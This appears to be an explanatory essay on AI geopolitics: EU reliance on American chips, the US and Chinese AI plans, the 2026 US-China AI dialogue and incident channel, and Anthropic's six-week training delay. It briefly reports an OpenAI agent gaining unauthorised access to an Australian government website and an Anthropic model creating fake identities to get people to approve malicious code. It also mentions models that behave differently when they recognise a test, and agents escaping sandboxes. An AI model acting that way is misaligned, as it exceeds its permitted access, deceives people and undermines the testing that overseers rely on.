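Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge, said "we want to be sure nobody has a kill switch", much like Putin's warning about someone pressing a button. The EU and Russia are both reacting to the same American strength, although Russia brought its problem on itself by invading Ukraine.

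Europe will find it difficult to become independent in AI. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the European Commission says the EU is determined to become "a global leader" in the field. The plan's main project is up to five "gigafactories", huge computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, at a cost of €20 billion. If each chip matched an H100, five gigafactories would hold about 3% of the worldwide stock counted in the Stanford survey, and somewhat more with newer models. Nearly all the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so Europe would still depend on an American company.

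All this weakens the American case for a common race against China, which assumes that allies share in the benefits of an American lead. They do as long as Washington keeps selling to them on acceptable terms, and most Europeans would still rather depend on the United States than on China. But a larger American lead also gives Washington more power over Europe. A European government can want America to stay ahead of China and still refuse to make its hospitals and armies wholly reliant on American models. Open-weight models are a cheap safeguard because no supplier can switch them off, but many of the best are Chinese.

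Britain has accepted more dependence on the United States than the EU has. In September 2025 the two countries signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. In December Washington suspended the agreement because of trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital companies.

### Too slow, or too ready to drop the rules?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, is the best-known critic of Europe's slowness. His 2024 report on competitiveness, which the Commission cites in its white paper, noted that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He blamed scarce venture capital, expensive energy, EU regulation and a market still divided by national rules. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.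 US Vice President JD Vance went further, warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

Digital rights groups think politicians are using the AI race as an excuse to weaken regulation, and they have some evidence. The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* reports that the EU's strategy for catching up with the United States and China also raised the possibility of amending the AI Act. The Commission had already withdrawn a proposed law to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, in a package that more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions condemned as a historic rollback of digital rights.

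The Commission also acted because member states could not agree on the compensation law, and because the technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules were late. A short delay to wait for the standards is sensible. But the security argument for weaker rules is poor, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Relaxing the rules on software that screens job applicants will not improve defences against Russian drones. Draghi's complaints about capital and divided markets are more relevant to defence, since a Ukrainian-style start-up in Europe may have to win over 27 defence ministries, each with its own purchasing rules.

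## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

Many countries outside Europe also have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In July 2025 the US and China published competing plans, three days apart, for how the rest of the world should get AI and on whose terms. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting accidents. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but the official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this.

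### Two plans in one week

The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. Most of its more than 90 measures are domestic, such as faster permits for data centres and fewer federal rules. It also supports research on controlling AI models and tests of whether frontier models could help someone build weapons.

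The Trump administration mainly wants other countries to buy American AI. Under its AI plan, the Commerce Department helps companies put together "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications for allies. The administration also wants allies to copy American export controls and to stop their companies from selling China what American companies may not. If they refuse, the plan suggests pressuring them with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule. American diplomats are to resist Chinese influence in international bodies that write AI rules.

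Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In the plan's 13 points, China invites other governments to share open-source software, build computing infrastructure, agree on standards and work through the United Nations. It also offers to help poorer countries train specialists. Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai.

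Suppose a health ministry in East Africa wants a chatbot for rural nurses. With an American package, it would rent some of the best models and chips, but Washington could later change the terms. With Chinese help, it might run Qwen on Huawei equipment and send its engineers to a course in Shanghai. It could keep the model whatever happened, but would still need China for spare parts and newer versions. China asks less of its partners than the United States does, since it doesn't tell them to stop trading with its rival. But an organisation based in Shanghai would put Beijing in a good position to influence standards, and Chinese companies would probably sell much of the infrastructure.

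### How the rivals came to talk

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, but officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting was about military uses, and the delegations were poorly matched. The Americans sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, with whom engineers could hardly compare ways of testing a model.

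Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to hold the talks and described the countries as the "two leading AI powers". The talks probably appeal to Beijing partly because they treat China as America's equal in AI.

The United States was interested in the talks partly as a source of information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials expected the talks to show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Chinese officials can learn about the United States in the same way.

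According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk two months before the conference, so the partnerships could at most have made Washington keener.

Fear of AI grew during the summer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities during a British security test and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, then left Anthropic and publicly accused it and other companies of gambling with people's lives. These events cannot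 have started the talks, but they made accidents an obvious subject for them.

Officials first discussed AI in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, led the American side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). All three were there mainly to negotiate trade. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry says the AI discussion was part of the eighth round of trade talks.

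This arrangement is practical because the trade negotiators meet often and report to the two presidents. But it also makes it easy to treat AI safety as something to trade for concessions on tariffs or chips. And it doesn't solve the problem with the Geneva talks, since finance ministers and vice-premiers don't test AI models.

### What the two governments announced in September

After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, both governments published their results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which lists AI seventh. The table compares the two texts and adds what each side later said about the Shenzhen meeting in November.

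| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
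| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | No such agreement; Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

The September texts match almost word for word except in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and told the United Nations that month that the US government would replace it in all its documents. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) quotes his remark that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but Xi's government did not adopt it.

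The new name is misleading because the dialogue covers AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. Someone who reads only the American text could think the two governments had begun to negotiate about superintelligence in the usual sense. The name will also make negotiations more awkward, because an official who wants to discuss rules only for AI that surpasses people now needs another word for it.

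The two sides also disagree about where the talks should lead. In September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan adds that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. China's 2025 plan for a world organisation is close to what Kratsios ruled out, so the dialogue has little chance of growing into the body that Li proposed.

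ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability depend less on the leaders' personal relationship. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Even modest talks were a change of tone for Trump. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that Trump had called beating China the main thing that mattered in the AI race.

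### What an alert would involve

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the published terms do not define an incident or state what each side must report, whereas Washington and Moscow agreed on what a missile launch was.

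If the OpenAI agent in the Australian case had entered a Chinese government website instead, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and then tell someone in Washington. American officials would have had to decide whether the case was serious enough to report, knowing that reporting it would mean admitting an intrusion and revealing something about what American models can do. Chinese officials would then have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident. It would have looked to them much like an attack by American intelligence, and a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident.

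The published terms name no office in either country that would send or receive such a message, and they include no way to verify its contents. The receiving government might also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and Beijing refused.

Specialists who want the talks to succeed have modest hopes for them. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, including cases already in the news, and add more later. This would avoid a long negotiation over what each side must disclose, and officials could practise using the channel on cases that reveal no secrets. Chan also thinks the talks' official status matters, because Chinese experts can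 speak more freely once Xi has approved the subject.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, hoped for something between cooperation and unlimited competition. In the same report, he suggested that engineers from the two countries compare methods for testing whether people could lose control of a model, and for testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. They could also discuss how to build sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Each country would benefit if the other's sandboxes worked, since an escaped agent can cross borders. Neither would have to slow down or reveal how it trains its models.

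None of this is arms control. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not the right approach for now. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need, and that standards and guidelines were more realistic.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing Chinese text

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). In the same report, he warned against illusions about their differences. On 18 November, Xi urged Asia-Pacific countries to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

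The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

The Chinese account is the official Xinhua report, carried by People's Daily as *Xi meets Trump in China's Shenzhen* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. His statement is general, and the report doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. The term "super intelligence" appears once, after farm products and energy in a list of subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation.

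Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, since Chinese summaries often leave things out. But the Chinese government has made no public commitment that anyone could hold it to. Neither the Xinhua report nor Reuters's account of the interview mentions the AI dialogue session that both governments had planned for November.

The last such agreement was much better documented. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published summaries. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended that the United States seek such a promise from China and Russia. The Lima statement has no means of verification either, but it concerns one clearly defined decision that very few people can make.

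Bessent's version covers far more, but its limits are unclear because he spoke first of "any military decisions that SI makes" and then of "major military actions". If a general approved an attack on an island and a thousand drones then chose their own targets for two days, the attack would satisfy a rule about major actions, because a human was involved in launching it. It would still break a rule about any military decision, because software decided on each strike.

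A promise to involve humans would also be very hard to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer studied a list of targets for an hour or approved it in ten seconds. Engineers could change a drone's software so that it chooses targets without human permission. The promise may not require either country to give anything up, since the Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and the PLA's newspaper says that AI will not replace commanders. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

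The understanding also leaves out Russia, whose drones already use AI in the war on Ukraine. Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, but Bessent named only Trump and Xi as having agreed.

### A lead as the best defence

In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions. Four days earlier, Washington had announced stricter chip rules, including the remote-access rule.

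Bessent is partly right about cyberattacks. A developer with the best model can use it to find weaknesses in important software and help fix them before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. But the owners of that software still have to install the fixes. A hospital that runs old, unpatched computers is vulnerable to attackers using last year's model. An American lead also doesn't stop criminals from using Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded.

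Chinese officials can also use Bessent's argument. The models best at finding such weaknesses are probably American, so Beijing has at least as much reason to think its safety depends on catching up. Talks could help by making each government surer of what the other is doing, which matters a great deal in the two-state game, but an exchange of views adds only a little certainty.

### The race as an argument against rules and pauses

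In American politics, the race with China has become a standard argument against slowing AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. Eric Schmidt opposed the pause, saying it would "simply benefit China".

The same argument has influenced American law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, arguing in part that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That July the AI Action Plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, saying American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome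 regulation" to win. When he agreed to the alert system with Xi in September 2026, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

Also in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for stricter regulation of frontier AI. He argued that this would require cooperation with China, but insisted that China must not become the dominant AI power. Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage. Each side seems to have assumed that any proposal to slow AI development was a trick by the other.

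The race argument is a strong objection to a long pause by one country. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep working, a seven-month American pause would let them catch up. The argument is a much weaker objection to rules that take little time to follow. A company that has to publish a safety plan needs some lawyers and engineers for a few weeks, while its chips keep running. China also regulates its own developers, who must pass a government security review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The review largely concerns political content, but it has not stopped them from staying close behind the Americans.

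Others agree with Leopold Aschenbrenner that a lead leaves room for caution. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei tied this to chip controls, which he thought could give democracies a lead to "spend" on understanding their models. On this view, a government should want both a lead and the delay that the lead allows.

The United States can slow down without falling behind only while it has a lead, however, and that lead may be shrinking. In October 2026, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored only about 3% lower than American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A gap that small can still represent months of work, especially on tests where the top scores are close to the maximum. The bigger difficulty is that no single American company controls the national lead. A company that slows down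 immediately loses customers to its American competitors, whatever happens in China.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Soon after the Shenzhen meeting, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models do what their developers intend). Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

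OpenAI's and Google's best models are close to Anthropic's, so if those companies carry on as before, Anthropic's six-week pause hardly shrinks the American lead and mainly hurts Anthropic. Critics of pauses might still think it helps China a lot, because six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 1% of seven months. A figure that small is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues, as does everyone else's. If it is about right, the delay barely sets the United States back in the race, but it also gives the world almost no extra time to prepare.

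The delay could still be worthwhile because Anthropic is using it to improve security, which makes it harder for anyone, including Chinese spies, to steal the next model. A theft could erase the American lead in a day, so even someone who cares only about beating China has that reason to welcome the delay.

Opponents of regulation can cite the delay as proof that companies will slow down without a law when they need to. Supporters can reply that a company acting alone could delay for only six weeks, and that a longer delay would require its competitors to stop too. The estimate of two to three days strengthens the supporters' case. But a pause of months would probably also have to include the leading Chinese developers, and Al Jazeera reported in September that Trump and Xi had both rejected calls to slow AI development. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami,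 where the main unresolved issue is tariffs.
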